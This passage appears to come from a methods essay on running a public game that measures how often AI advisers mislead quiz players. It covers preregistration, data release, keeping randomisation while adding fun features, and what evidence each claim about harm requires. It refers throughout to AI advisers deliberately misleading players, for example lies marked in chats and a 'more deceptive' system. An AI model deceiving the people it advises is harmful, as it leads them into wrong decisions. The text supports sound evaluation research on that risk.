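A public game produces data every day, so the team may be tempted to stop when the results look good. If it tests for a difference after each tenth of its planned sample and stops as soon as the result is significant, it will find a difference about 19% of the time when none exists, instead of 5%. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, guards against this. The plan should fix the estimand, the number of players, the main analysis, the rules for excluding people and how to handle advisers that give up.

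*The Richest Paradigm You're Not Using* (2026), a paper on research with commercial video games, also recommends preregistration because that field has a history of flexible analysis and selective reporting. It advises recording players' gaming history in detail. For this game, experience with chatbots probably matters more, but both are easy to ask about.

A public plan can still include a flawed test. Jones and colleagues planned to test whether a good track record made an adviser more persuasive by comparing the last conversation with the first. They later realised that the adviser defended a true answer in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. The planned test found no significant change, but a fairer comparison suggested that GPT-5's success rate had risen from 74% to 90%. Because the plan was public, readers can see that the fairer comparison was added later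 and decide how much to trust it.

After the game ends, the team should publish every judgement, with the player's group, the round, the question and the version of the AI system. It should include judgements from players who left early. It should hold back the chats, which may contain personal details, and the wording of the anchor questions, which it needs for next year. Other researchers could apply for access to both.

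### Fun and control

Many of these choices make the game duller. *Using games to understand the mind* (Allen, Brändle and colleagues, 2024) recommends games because they are intuitive and fun, and so can attract more people, and more varied people, than a laboratory experiment. It also acknowledges that games have drawbacks compared with standard experiments. A game that nobody finishes is no better than one that measures the wrong thing, so the team can't always choose experimental control over fun.

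A valid design can often keep the fun parts of a game by moving them. Players who have to wait for their results can get a reveal at the end, with each of the adviser's lies marked in the chat. Players who had no adviser can have one in a second session, which doesn't count towards the main analysis. A story about a crooked quiz-show host wouldn't harm the comparison between A and B if everyone saw it, though it would put players on their guard and lower the share fooled by each.

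Other features that attract players would bias the comparison. If players could choose their adviser, assignment would no longer be random. Letting them choose topics after meeting the adviser would be almost as bad, because someone who had just caught it lying about physics might switch to history. Matching the difficulty to each player's skill would keep people playing longer, but it would give the more deceptive system easier questions if its players made more mistakes.

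When it isn't clear whether features such as music and animations are harmless, the team can give them to a random half of the players and check whether the gap between A and B is the same in both halves. Detecting a change in the gap takes far more players than detecting the gap itself. If the team can detect a 3-point gap with 1,700 players per system, it can detect only a gap of about 4 points within each half, and the gaps in the two halves would have to differ by about 6 points for it to detect the difference. Fun features are also the most likely to bring in the extra players.

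### What each claim requires

A team that only wants to rank two systems can skip the bridging sample, but predicting harm requires much more than a quiz. Akbulut and colleagues found that their chatbot made people more willing to invest a bonus in a financial task, but had no detectable effect on whether they gave up a bonus to try a food supplement. Success in one area is therefore weak evidence that a system will succeed in another.

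| Claim | Design features it requires |
|---|---|
| System A misleads players more often than system B | Random assignment by player; the same instructions and fixed versions; a weak baseline; many questions; feedback only at the end; first sessions only; drop-out reported by group |
| People are becoming easier or harder to fool | The features above, plus an anchor system and anchor questions in every edition, and the same questions each time about players' experience with AI |
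| System A would mislead a given share of the public | A group with no adviser; a bridging sample from each country the claim covers; questions like those people really ask an AI; a realistic share of misleading advice |
| System A would cause a given amount of harm | The features in the row above, plus a realistic task in the area concerned; no more warning than users normally get; decisions with real consequences; a follow-up weeks later; separate data on how often people meet such advice and what their mistakes cost |
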